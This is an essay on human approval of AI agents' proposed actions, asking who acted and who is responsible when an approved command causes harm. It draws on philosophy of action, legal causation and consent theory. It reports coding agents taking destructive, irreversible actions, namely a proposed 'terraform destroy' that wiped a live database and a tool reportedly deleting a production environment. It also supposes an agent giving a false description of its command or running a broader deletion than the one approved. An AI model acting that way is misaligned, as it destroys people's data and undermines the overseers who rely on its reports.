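# Human approval of AI-proposed actions: whose action is the result?

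## What does a human approver do, and why is it unclear whose action follows?

Many AI systems now edit files, run commands and change live databases as well as answer questions. Because a mistake in these actions can do serious damage, developers often set up such a system to stop before certain steps and wait for a person, the approver, to say yes. When the approver says yes and the system goes ahead, it is unclear whether the resulting action is the approver's, the system's, or both.

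Take a software developer, Maya, who has a coding agent (an AI program that writes code and runs commands on a computer) at work on her company's systems. The agent asks to run a command that it describes as "clear old test data". Maya clicks approve, the agent runs the command, and the company's customer records are gone. The episode has five steps:

1. The agent composes a command (the proposal).
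2. The agent puts a short summary of the command on Maya's screen (the description).
3. Maya clicks (the approval).
4. The agent runs the command (the execution).
5. The database loses the customer records (the outcome).

Maya may rely on the description alone, but the computer carries out only the command. If the description is false or careless, the agent does something other than what she agreed to. A command that matches its description can still do harm if circumstances have changed.

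That is roughly what happened to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who founded the online learning community DataTalks.Club. Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that he lost years of course data while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Grigorev gave the details in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with the software vendor Rootly. He was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a stored record of what exists. The record was on his old laptop, so on the new one Terraform started to create about a hundred components where he expected five or six. He stopped it and had the agent delete the extra ones. Meanwhile, he copied the old record to the new laptop, and the agent unpacked it into the folder it was working in. The agent then proposed to stop deleting components one by one and run "terraform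 destroy", which removes everything in the record. The command's wording was plain and the proposal made sense to Grigorev, but he had not noticed that the record now listed his live system. The command deleted the database and its backups, though Amazon later recovered a copy that it had kept.

We still don't know why Maya approved the command. She may have read it, checked which database it pointed to and judged it safe. In that case she gave a considered approval, meaning that she approved because she had understood and weighed this particular proposal. Or she may have been rubber-stamping, clicking as she had on the previous forty requests and would have on nearly anything. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people who rely on AI in this way end up not reviewing the code at all.

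### Gates and vetoes

Engineers use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can effectively produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if and only if every run produces an output when nobody outside the process intervenes, but the person can step in and prevent, change or override it. The first arrangement is an approval gate, where nothing happens until someone says yes, and the second is a veto arrangement.

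We can tell whether Maya works under an approval gate or a veto arrangement by what happens if she goes to lunch just as the request comes up. Under an approval gate, the request waits, and the customer records are still there when she returns. Under a veto arrangement, her screen might show a thirty-second countdown with a cancel button, and the records are gone by the time she gets back.

An older scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, includes both arrangements. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it allows the human a limited time to veto. On this scale, the difference is a one-step increase in machine authority. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between the levels. The lunch test supports their argument, although a person who is watching closely and ready to cancel may feel little difference.

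Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even when it is routine, and they include the word "effectively" in their definition to ensure this. Suppose company policy requires Maya to approve every deletion with a click, and she has never refused. The agent may have chosen the command and written it out, but none of that affects the database until she clicks. Her habit of approving explains why she clicks, but the click is still a gate because the deletion would not happen without it.

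This result is limited, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. On their account, someone who must click "approve" for every decision, but does so without real judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer. Oversight requires preparation and a real ability to intervene.

Under a veto arrangement, a person may watch the countdown, understand the command and let it run. According to Baum and Laux, she makes no causal difference to that particular deletion, which would have happened even if no one had been watching. They do not consider her watching pointless, since she would have stopped a defective command and she vouches for this one by letting it pass. Still, it is awkward that she is not causally necessary for the result, while someone who carelessly clicks to approve a command that cannot run without approval is. Anyone who thinks responsibility should follow care and understanding will not be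 able to assign it from the causal structure alone.

A person's control over a system can also vary from one process to another. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes but chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. Similarly, the agent needed Maya's click to run the command, but not to choose the data the command would match or to write the description. Somebody had also decided earlier which requests would reach her. Claude Code, as Nolan notes, lets users specify which actions require permission, and some coders prefer to let it decide more on its own to save time.

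Grigorev was one of them, but it is hard to say whether he approved the action or only failed to veto it. He had the agent in a mode that skips permission checks, so the software would not have held the command for his approval. But the agent proposed the command in conversation, and he went along with it. Rootly says he approved the command, while Grigorev's own description, "I saw it and didn't stop it", fits a veto he didn't use. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, the answer depends on whether the agent would have gone ahead if he had said nothing, which is unclear from his account.

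### A chain with two sides

In Maya's case, the agent proposes an action, she approves it, and the agent carries it out. Either of them can be seen as the intermediary. Maya wants the old test data gone, and the agent comes between her click and the outcome, but she also comes between the agent's proposal and the outcome.

A manager who tells a clerk to shred a file supplies the idea, and the clerk carries it out. A consultant who recommends shredding the file also supplies the idea, but leaves the act to the client. It is fairly natural to trace the shredding back to the manager in the first case, and only as far as the client in the second. An approval gate mixes the two arrangements, so neither comparison fits completely. Maya is like the manager because the act goes ahead on her word, and like the client because the idea came from someone else. The agent both recommends the shredding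 and carries it out.

Companies already argue about whether to blame a person or the AI. According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, engineers in Amazon's cloud division let the company's Kiro coding tool make certain changes in December 2025. The tool reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost the use of a system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the interruption was brief, affected one service in one region, and came from "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not from AI. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

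Amazon has an interest in defending its own product, and the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. But their accounts are more compatible than they seem, because an engineer can leave a tool with more access than it should have, and the tool can then take the destructive step. Calling this user error assigns fault without settling who deleted the environment.

### When a result counts as someone's action

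Philosophers usually start from the causal theory of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes as possibly the most widespread view. On this theory, behaviour is an intentional action because the agent's own intention or reasons cause it. A person's arm going up is an action if their intention to raise it causes the movement, but not if it goes up because someone tickles them in their sleep.

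The cause must also produce the action in the right way. When the route is too irregular, philosophers call it a deviant causal chain. Donald Davidson, who pioneered the modern theory, imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. Wanting this unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold, so his desire causes him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally. In another of Davidson's examples, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

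John Bishop coined the word "heteromesial" for a causal route that runs from one agent's intention to the matching behaviour through a second agent's intentional actions. In the best-known case, from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and produces the movements that fit them. Buckareff (2025) notes in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that philosophers disagree about whether every such route prevents the action from being the first agent's. Buckareff also holds that the intermediary need not be an agent, so long as it carries out its designer's intentions by proxy.

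Maya meant to click, and her intention led to the click in the normal way. If anything went wrong, it happened after the click, so her case is more like the gunman's than the climber's. But unlike the gunman, who wanted his victim dead, Maya never wanted the customer records deleted. So the causal theory gives one easy answer, that she did not delete them intentionally.

Maya may still have deleted the customer records. Davidson gives the example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. On his view, these are three descriptions of a single action. The person intentionally flips the switch and turns on the light, but unintentionally alerts the burglar. If Maya's click works like the switch, then she deleted the records unintentionally. The comparison is questionable because, unlike the wiring behind a light switch, the system behind Maya's button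 generated the command before running it.

Even if the command had removed only old test data, as Maya wanted, one could still ask whether she cleared the data or the agent did it with her permission.

### Who acted, whose judgement, who answers

The lost records raise three separate questions, which may have different answers: who deleted them, whose judgement the deletion expressed, and who must answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* has an example similar to Maya's, in which a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. Their ignorance is a reason to doubt that they are to blame, but not that they caused the explosion.

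A person can also be necessary to an outcome without judging it independently. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who weighs a computed risk score alongside an independent view of the case, with a surgeon, who can see certain tissue boundaries only through a digital overlay. Both are necessary to what happens. Baum and Laux's proposed test is whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. Maya could have, if she can read the command and look up the database. If she has only the words "clear old test data", her view that the deletion is safe is mostly the agent's assessment.

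Philosophers distinguish three kinds of responsibility that are at stake here. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses that person's own values and judgement. Someone is answerable for an act when others can ask them to explain and justify it, and accountable when blame, praise or sanction is fitting. Gary Watson, who distinguished attributability from accountability, held that attributable acts show something about what a person stands for. Accountability raises a concern about fairness that attributability does not, because it exposes people to adverse treatment. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory needs all three. Attributability relates to the question about judgement, and the other two relate to the question about who must answer.

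Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker with the same main title, rejects this division and maintains that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. For Smith, accountability is answerability where someone has violated an obligation to others, and attributability is not a form of responsibility. People are not responsible for their height, for example, because it makes no sense to demand that they justify it. But Smith holds that people do answer for many unintentional omissions and for much of what they fail to notice, since these generally reflect what they take to matter. If Maya approved the command without looking at it, she could not avoid responsibility by replying that she had formed no judgement about it, because someone could ask her why she had not looked.

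Even on Smith's view, though, a person who has to explain an action may have a good answer. If the description was false and Maya had no way to check it, she may deserve no blame for her click.

In his account of losing his database, Grigorev separates the question of who acted from the question of who is to blame. He says that Claude ran the command and also proposed destroying everything at once, which seemed sensible to him at the time, but he does not think Claude is to blame.

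## Can an outcome be your action when another agent carries it out?

Grigorev is right that Claude ran the command, but Grigorev may also have destroyed the database. We say that a king built a palace or that a landlord evicted a tenant, knowing that masons laid the stones and bailiffs changed the locks. Whether such statements are literally true depends on how far a person's action extends beyond their own body, and on whether it can include what somebody else does.

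### One event, many descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), and later Davidson held that a single event can have many descriptions, and that a person may do it intentionally under some of them but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their views differ in many respects, but both explain action in general in terms of intentional action. Davidson's *Agency* (1971) gives the example of Hamlet, who kills a man hiding behind a curtain without knowing that the man is Polonius. There is only one killing, so the same act is intentional under the description "killing the man behind the curtain" but not under "killing Polonius".

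By Davidson's test, a person is the agent of an event if and only if what they did was intentional under some description. If a man deliberately spills the contents of his cup, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee, he does not spill the coffee intentionally. Spilling it is still his action, because he meant to spill what was in the cup. If someone jogs his hand, the spill is not his action, although he might still say "I spilled the coffee".

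Mistakes also count as actions under this test. Nobody can intentionally misread a sign, but someone who misreads a sign is still reading it intentionally. Likewise, an approver who says yes to a command they misunderstand has still approved it.

Joel Feinberg coined the term "accordion effect" for our habit of stretching the description of an action to include its consequences. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) retells his example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul or that he killed him. Similarly, in Davidson's example, a person alerts a burglar by turning on a light.

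Davidson argues that describing an action by its effects doesn't make those effects part of the action. He imagines a queen who kills the king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she doesn't need to do anything more for the poison to kill him. So her killing the king is the same event as her moving her hand, described by its effect. Davidson concludes that all our actions are movements of our bodies, if we interpret "movement" broadly enough to include decisions, and that "the rest is up to nature".

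Philosophers now call such movements basic actions, meaning things a person does directly, not by doing something else. Killing the king is a non-basic action, since the queen does it by moving her hand. Alvin Goldman, unlike Davidson, treats the killing as a separate action that the hand movement generates. This difference matters little in Maya's case. Her basic action is pressing down a finger. She clicks the button by doing that, and she approves the command by clicking. If the accordion effect extends to the final result, she also deletes the customer records by approving the command.

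The accordion effect requires little of the agent. Davidson describes a naval officer who presses a button, believing it will ring for tea. The button fires a torpedo, which sinks the battleship *Bismarck*. According to Davidson, the officer sank the *Bismarck*, though he would not have done so if a wave had thrown him against the button. By this standard, the result of nearly any deliberate click counts as the person's action, however little they know about what the click sets off.

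### When another person steps in

Only machinery connects the officer's button to the outcome. In a footnote, Davidson considers a case involving another person, in which Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and Smith shoots him intentionally. Davidson thinks it would plainly be wrong to say that Jones did the shooting, but he leaves open whether Jones killed Clifford.

Part of the difference lies in the verbs. "Shoot" describes a particular way of causing a death, and Jones didn't do it that way, while "kill" leaves the method open. Fockner explains that Feinberg's version of the accordion effect works only where the language has a verb for causing the outcome, such as "kill", and that verb is true of the person. Causing someone to move a finger, for example, is not the same as moving that person's finger. Davidson's version has no such restriction, because on his view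 agents cause whatever their actions cause. On either version, the answer may differ from verb to verb. "Ran the command" is like "shot", and is true only of the coding agent, not of Maya. "Cleared the data" is more like "killed", and could be true of both.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set a firmer limit in *Causation in the Law*. They hold that a harm doesn't count as a consequence of what someone did if another person's free, informed and deliberate act comes in between. Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, quotes their reasoning. The basic cases of responsibility are those where we say simply "He pushed it" or "He broke it". When a careless camper starts a forest fire, we can treat this as an extended version of these cases, because the fire needed only normal conditions, such as dry leaves and a breeze. But if a passer-by takes a burning branch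 to a neighbour's barn, the case no longer resembles "He did it", and we don't say that the camper burned the barn.

An intervening act must meet all three conditions to break the causal chain. A postman who unknowingly delivers a bomb does not break the chain between the bomber and the explosion, because his act was not informed.

Under this principle, whether Maya's approval breaks the causal chain between the agent's proposal and the outcome depends on whether she understands the command. If she understands it and approves it, her approval is a free, informed and deliberate act, and the outcome traces back to her and no further, as it does to a client who takes a consultant's advice. If she has no idea what the command does, her click doesn't break the chain, just as the postman's delivery doesn't. The agent's execution also comes between her click and the outcome, but it can break the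 chain only if an AI system is capable of free and deliberate acts, which is disputed.

Hired killings and orders are hard cases for the principle. A hired killer acts freely, knows what he is doing and has thought about it, so on a strict reading his client's only action was to pay him. But many people would say that Stalin killed Trotsky, although nobody would say that Stalin struck him, since it was Ramón Mercader who did that with an ice axe. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, suggests that a sentence like "Stalin killed Trotsky" can be true if we can see the killer as having enabled the person behind him to cause the death.

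Blomberg's main argument is that we can settle who is to blame without settling what "kill" means. In the central case, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, though Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting a 0.8 probability that this will lead to Mouzone's death. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, with the same 0.8 chance of success, and argues that Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in both. In the first case, Omar is fully blameworthy too.

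The argument starts from the claim that people directly control only their decisions and bodily movements. Stringer moves his finger in the gun case and his lips and tongue in the Omar case. A person who is responsible for an action is also responsible for its outcome if they intended and foresaw that the action would cause the outcome in roughly the way it did. Stringer meets this condition whether he causes the outcome through a gun or through Omar.

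One objection is that nobody can cause another person's free act. Blomberg replies that this would make it hard to explain ordinary events such as asking for directions and getting an answer. Critics also say that a human intermediary makes the causal link too fragile, since Omar might have given up if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. Blomberg accepts that the link is often fragile, but notes that agreements and relations of authority usually make it robust. A fragile link also doesn't rule out responsibility, since a serial killer who used absurdly complicated contraptions would still be responsible for the killings.

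The argument assumes that people can be responsible for outcomes that are partly a matter of luck. Someone who thinks we are responsible only for what we directly control will reject it, but they will also have to say that a lone gunman is responsible only for moving his finger and not for the death.

Blomberg's case is strong on who must answer for a killing, but it leaves open who did it. Blomberg accepts that Stringer may not have killed anyone. So even if the coding agent alone deleted the customer records, Maya could still be to blame.

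Some philosophers set stricter conditions than Blomberg does. David Atenasio holds that one person is responsible for another's action only if she authorised the other to act on her behalf. Eric Wiland's account applies where two people act jointly and one takes direction from the other. Stringer has neither relationship with Omar. Maya gives the agent explicit permission to run a particular command, which connects her more closely to the command's execution than Stringer's remark connects him to the shooting. But Maya didn't want to lose any customer records, whereas Stringer wanted Mouzone dead.

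### When another agent moves your body

Another agent can also enter the chain earlier. In Peacocke's example, a man intends to raise his arm, and a neurophysiologist reads the intention and chooses to stimulate the nerves that lift the arm. The man's intention caused the movement, and a different intention would have led to a different movement. Peacocke nonetheless denies that the man raised his arm, because people must be the originators of their own actions. He therefore adds to the causal theory the condition that the route from an intention to the behaviour must not run through another person's intentions.

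Bishop thinks this excludes too much. He imagines an assistant who holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. When the patient decides to raise an arm, the signal gets through only because the assistant is intentionally holding the wires, but the patient still raises the arm. So Bishop excludes heteromesial routes only when the other agent takes over the person's direct control. The neurophysiologist does take over, since how the man's body moves is wholly up to him, even if his policy is to follow the man's intentions.

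Bishop also offers a test based on feedback. When we move, signals about the position of our limbs normally return to the brain and let us adjust. Bishop requires that this feedback, if it goes to anyone, go to the person whose action it is. The feedback goes to the patient when the assistant is holding the patient's wires, but in Peacocke's case it goes to the neurophysiologist.

Buckareff defends Bishop's exclusion and extends it from movements to decisions, using an example from Derk Pereboom. Neuroscientists press a button that makes a man called Plum reason more selfishly, which ensures that he decides to commit murder. Buckareff argues that Plum has not intentionally decided anything, because the intervention changes the kind of process taking place, much as an antidote turns a poisoning into a failed attempt to poison someone. If the neuroscientists had pledged to help Plum achieve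 whatever he wanted, they would be more like a reliable brain implant and would share responsibility with him for the decision.

Aguilar, in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, doubts that anyone has correctly separated the cases where the result is your action from the cases where it isn't. Peacocke's rule against any causal chain that includes another person's action seems arbitrary, because the causal theory already lets an intention work through nerves and wires, and nobody has explained why another person's action should be different. Aguilar argues that Bishop's feedback test also fails. If the neurophysiologist can carry signals from the man's brain to his arm, he can also carry signals back. The man would then pass the test, though it would still seem wrong to say that he had raised his arm.

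Maya's case doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. Peacocke's neurophysiologist produces the man's bodily movement, so the man performs no basic action of his own. Maya moves her own finger, and the coding agent starts running the command only afterwards. Aguilar also distinguishes the medical cases from ordinary dealings between people, in which one person's basic action leads to another's. The agent does influence Maya before she clicks, but it does so through a description of the command that she reads and can question, not by adjusting her brain.

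Another agent's involvement therefore doesn't by itself stop the outcome from being Maya's action. But the agent can still have something like the neurophysiologist's power after she clicks, if it can choose which command to run. The click is still hers, but that choice can break the connection between the click and the result. Whether the result is her action therefore depends on whether the execution matches what she approved.

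An outcome can't match a plan perfectly. Bernstein (2018) points out in *Deviant Causation and the Law* that even the best planner doesn't know in advance the exact second or precise manner of a death. It also isn't enough for the outcome to resemble the plan. In one of Bernstein's cases, an assassin shoots at a victim and misses, but the noise wakes a rival assassin, who shoots the victim dead. The victim dies by gunshot, as planned, and would have lived if the first assassin had not fired. But the rival was carrying out a different plan, and Bernstein thinks the assassin who missed has only attempted murder.

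How much an action can vary and still count as approved depends on what the approver thought she was approving. Maya wouldn't care whether the deletion took two seconds or ten, but she would care which database it affected.

### Three versions of Maya's click

Suppose Maya reads the command, checks that it points to the old test data and clicks to approve it, and the agent then does exactly what she understood it would do. Her click causes the deletion in the way she expected, and she intends it under the description "clearing the old test data". She has cleared the data, much as a manager has written to a customer when she signs a letter and an assistant posts it. The command was fixed when Maya approved it, so even an agent capable of free and deliberate acts would have had nothing left to decide. This does not rule out that the agent cleared the data too, and it does not show whether the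 judgement behind the deletion was Maya's own.

A command can also do something terrible even when it matches what the approver agreed to. Davidson describes another naval officer, who aims a torpedo at a ship he thinks is the *Tirpitz* but sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* is his action because it is the same event as his attack on the ship in front of him. Grigorev's case is similar, if going along with the command counts as approving it. He agreed to destroy everything in the record, and his live system was in the record. On Davidson's test, destroying it was his unintentional action, even though Claude ran the command.

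Now suppose Maya approves a harmless command, but the agent runs into an error and tries a broader deletion that she never saw. Her click started the episode, but it permitted a different command. Imagine that the officer's button really does ring for tea, and that a crewman who hears the bell decides to fire a torpedo. It would be absurd to say that the officer sank the ship. If the agent is like the crewman, Maya did not delete the records, but if it is like a badly wired button, Davidson's test implies that she did, although unintentionally. So the answer here depends heavily on what sort of thing the agent is, unlike in the case where everything goes to plan.

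If the agent runs the exact command that Maya clicked on, but the description was false, the case is much closer to the original tea button. She meant her click to do one thing and it did another, so by Davidson's test she deleted the customer records. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, it matters how the description came to be false. If someone wrote it to trick her, the deletion traces back to that person, and Maya is in the position of the postman. If the description was merely careless, nobody made an informed choice to delete customer records, and the principle gives no reason to break the causal chain at any point.

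Davidson's verdict is less harsh than it sounds. He observes that we are typically accusing someone when we say what they did, and excusing or justifying them when we say what they intended. "You deleted the customer records" and "I was trying to clear the test data" can both be true of Maya's click.

Finally, suppose that the agent would have deleted the data without her. Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, discusses an athlete who hires a thug to maim a rival. The thug forgets the deal but later maims the rival because she insulted him in the street, without realising who she is. Saba Bazargan-Forward, whose theory Blomberg is criticising, holds that the agreement still gives the attack the purpose of helping the athlete win, and that the athlete is accountable for that purpose. Blomberg disagrees, because the athlete's reasons played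 no part in why the thug attacked. But even Bazargan-Forward does not think the agreement alone makes the athlete accountable for the attack itself.

The same could happen with a faulty approval gate. If the agent had already started the deletion when Maya clicked to approve it, her approval did not cause it. Although she was willing to clear the data and tried to, she didn't do it.

The case is harder if Maya's click started the command but a timer would have started it a minute later anyway. This would not be an approval gate by Baum and Laux's definitions, since the deletion could go ahead without her. Still, the deletion that took place began with her click, and a gunman who shoots someone dead has killed them even if another gunman was waiting to do it. The usual legal test for causation, which Bernstein describes, is whether the outcome would have occurred without the person's act.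 By that test, Maya's click seems to have made no difference, unless we treat a deletion one minute later as a different event.

Companies that ask several people to approve the same action can face a related problem. If two approvals are enough to release a command and six engineers click approve before it runs, no single click is necessary or sufficient. Blomberg considers a similar case, taken from Bazargan-Forward, in which hundreds of criminals give a villain far more money than she needs to hire a hitman. Blomberg wants to say that each donor is to some extent accountable for the hiring, perhaps as a member of the group that paid for it, but is less sure about cases like this one.

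## What makes a considered approval the approver's own act?

By Davidson's test, the naval officer who only wanted tea sank the *Bismarck*, so a result can be someone's action even if it has very little to do with them. A considered approval seems to connect a person to the result more closely. In the version where Maya checks the command before approving it, the agent does just what she expected. Suppose she has also found that nobody has used the data since spring and decided that the storage space is worth more than the data.

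Most people would call this deletion hers. They might say so because she controlled it, because it reflected her judgement or because she authorised it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

### Control

Harry Frankfurt offered an alternative to the causal theory in *The Problem of Action* (1978). He held that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it. In his example, which Di Nucci quotes in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), a car coasts downhill and the driver, content with its speed and direction, never intervenes. The car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci thinks that guidance also explains why Davidson's climber did not let go of the rope intentionally, since he had lost control of his grip.

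While the agent waits for an answer, Maya can stop the deletion as easily as the driver can brake. Once she clicks, a two-second deletion leaves her no time to step in. She is then like an archer who can't steer an arrow in flight and has to rely on having aimed well. She could keep guiding a slower process, as Grigorev did when he stopped Terraform partway through.

Frankfurt's example resembles a veto arrangement more than an approval gate. Like the driver who is content to coast, someone who understands the command and watches the countdown, ready to cancel, is content to let the command run. Baum and Laux hold that she makes no causal difference to that deletion, but on Frankfurt's view she may still be guiding it. So if control is what makes an outcome one's own, carefully deciding not to veto an action can make the result one's own as much as carefully approving it.

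John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of moral responsibility on a related idea, guidance control. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, introduces it with two cases. In the first, he steers a working car to the right and could have steered it to the left. In the second, he steers to the right in the same way, but the steering has a fault he doesn't know about, and the car would have gone right whatever he did. Fischer says he has guidance control in both cases, but he has regulative control, the power to make things go differently, only in the first. He argues that responsibility doesn't require regulative control.

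The two theories disagree about an approver who could not have stopped the command. Suppose a bug makes Maya's reject button run the command too. If she approves for her own reasons and never touches the reject button, she can still have guidance control in Fischer's sense. But unlike Frankfurt's driver, she is not in a position to intervene. Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. In another paper, Di Nucci argues that this claim conflicts with Frankfurt's later account of guidance.

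Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person has guidance control of an action if and only if it comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism (as set out in Todd and Tognazzini's *A Problem for Guidance Control*, 2008). "Mechanism" here means the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it is responsive, we keep the mechanism the same and imagine situations in which there is a sufficient reason to act differently. The person must recognise such reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense, and in at least one of these situations must act differently because of the reason.

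Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the pattern with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If the buyer would see that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is, something is wrong with how the buyer responds to reasons. Likewise, an approver who would refuse to delete one customer's record but agree to delete all of them would fail the test. Maya passes it, because she would have noticed and refused if the command had named the live database or if a colleague had started using the test data again.

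The mechanism must also be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing and secret brain stimulation. Fischer holds that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which involves seeing themselves as agents whose choices affect the world. He admits that many philosophers find this unconvincing and says his theory could do without it. Maya presumably sees her way of reviewing commands as her own, even though an AI system prompts her to use it.

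Having control over an action doesn't always make it one's own. *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (Fischer, 1999) discusses an example from Keith Wyma. When Wyma was four and learning to ride a bicycle, his father ran alongside with his arms around him, ready to catch him but not holding him up. Wyma concludes that the ride was his own. His father was as ready to intervene as the coasting driver, but he didn't ride the bicycle, because his son was already riding it. If the coding agent is more like the child than the car, Maya's control makes her responsible for letting it go ahead, but doesn't show that the deletion is her act alone.

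### Judgement

A person can also control an outcome while carrying out someone else's judgement, as junior officials often do. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) argues that AI tools can put human decision-makers in this position even when the final decision is formally theirs.

Zeiser imagines Susan, a recruiter with many applicants for one job. Working alone, she would judge the candidates by what she values on her company's behalf. She tries to hire a diverse staff but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and she likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. These value judgements make the decision hers. To save time, she uses an AI tool that ranks the applicants and recommends the promising ones. She understands the tool fairly well but doesn't know exactly how it weighs experience against education, or what it does with a candidate's stated commitment to diversity.

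If Susan follows the recommendation without grasping which qualities decided it, the result is what Zeiser calls an attributability gap, in which a tool presupposes values that significantly influence a decision and the person making the decision hasn't endorsed them as their own. This can happen even when the tool has every fact about the candidates right, because it may still rank them by standards that Susan doesn't share. The gap doesn't excuse her, since she may deserve blame for relying on the tool carelessly even if the decision expresses little of her own judgement.

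Deleting data involves value judgements, as hiring does, though it looks more technical. Suppose the agent's command removes all test data more than ninety days old. Whoever chooses that cut-off assumes that ninety days is long enough, that storage matters more than being able to repeat an old test, and that deleting is better than archiving. The agent made these judgements when it wrote the command. If Maya sees them and agrees, they are hers as well.

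Zeiser's first remedy is therefore to make a tool's value-judgements visible, so that people can endorse or reject them. Current methods of explaining AI systems only partly achieve this. A heat map can show which region of a medical image influenced a system's output, but not whether it was reasonable to rely on that region. Some systems recommend cancer treatments by predicting what other doctors would choose, which makes it even harder to say which values justify the recommendation. Maya has an advantage over Susan because she can read the command and see the ninety days, but she can't see why the agent picked that number.

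An approval isn't the approver's own act just because their values happen to match the tool's criteria. A recruiter may happen to value the features the tool uses without knowing which ones it uses. Zeiser denies that the resulting decision expresses the recruiter's agency. If the recruiter had different values, the tool would still make the same recommendation, and the recruiter, not knowing the basis for it, would still follow it. Similarly, if Maya would have chosen ninety days herself but never notices the number, she hasn't judged the cut-off to be right, even though it suits her.

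This matters most when a decision affects someone's life or liberty. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that respect for human dignity then requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if human experts agree that the AI system got it right.

Zeiser also suggests letting people adjust a tool to their own values. If Maya had told the agent at the start to keep anything less than ninety days old, the cut-off would already have reflected her judgement when she read the command. Another strategy is for the tool to supply only information and leave the value-judgements to the user. For example, a system might classify a mole as potentially cancerous and leave the user to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing.

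But Zeiser warns that information is not free of values, because developers decide what to measure, which data to collect and what counts as fair. The description on Maya's screen is not free of values either. It recommends nothing, but the words "old" and "test" suggest that nobody will miss the data.

Nobody could examine every assumption of this kind. Zeiser accepts that people have to rely on scientists' findings and other people's testimony, and suggests that attributability comes in degrees. That makes the account more realistic, but it leaves no clear point at which the decision becomes Maya's.

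*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, applies a more lenient standard. Its rules for classifying conversations do not count a user's action as distorted if the user weighed the AI's input against their own judgement and chose deliberately, even if the outcome was poor. They also exclude technical advice that didn't work, unless value-laden decisions were involved. Maya's approval easily meets this standard. But the standard is meant to identify actions that AI has distorted, and an action can be undistorted even if the person doesn't fully own the decision in Zeiser's sense.

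### Authorisation

In the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave a different account of owning an action. For Hobbes, an actor is someone who speaks or acts for another, and the author is the person who owns the actor's words and actions. Authority is the right to do something, and an actor gets it by "commission, or license" from the person whose right it is. When an actor with authority makes an agreement, it binds the author as if the author had made it in person.

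In Hobbes's account, an author doesn't have to supervise the actor or make the actor's judgements. If a merchant authorises a representative to buy wool, the purchase is the merchant's act, even though the representative picks the wool and settles the price. By the same reasoning, Maya's approval could make the deletion her act simply because she gave it.

*Advance research directives* describes a similar view, held by some writers on medical ethics, that consent is a declarative speech act that changes what people are allowed to do. If A consents to B's doing something, B may do it, and a third person has neither the duty nor the right to stop B. On this view, whether consent is valid doesn't depend on how much the person giving it understands. Maya's click works the same way. Until she clicks, a colleague who sees the agent about to run the command should stop it, and afterwards the colleague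 can leave it alone.

Understanding probably makes some difference to whether an approval is the approver's own act. *Contentment is not consent*, an article on the liberty of disabled people, sets out the philosopher Tom Dougherty's principle that consent is valid only if the person is in a good enough position to decide. This requires understanding the risks, the benefits and the alternatives. Dougherty thinks that valid consent is impossible if a patient and a medic share no language, however well they get on. Refusal has no such requirement, according to the article, because someone who refuses is only declining to let others exercise a power over them.

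If Dougherty's principle extends to approval gates, Maya can properly reject a command she doesn't understand but can't properly authorise it. Authorising a command still requires less than endorsing it. She could understand the deletion, think it unwise and authorise it anyway because her manager wants it done.

Because authorisation does not depend on good judgement, it can matter even where an AI system would decide better than people. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that a society must authorise certain decisions itself to be autonomous. An argument for handing decisions to whoever makes them best does not account for this requirement.

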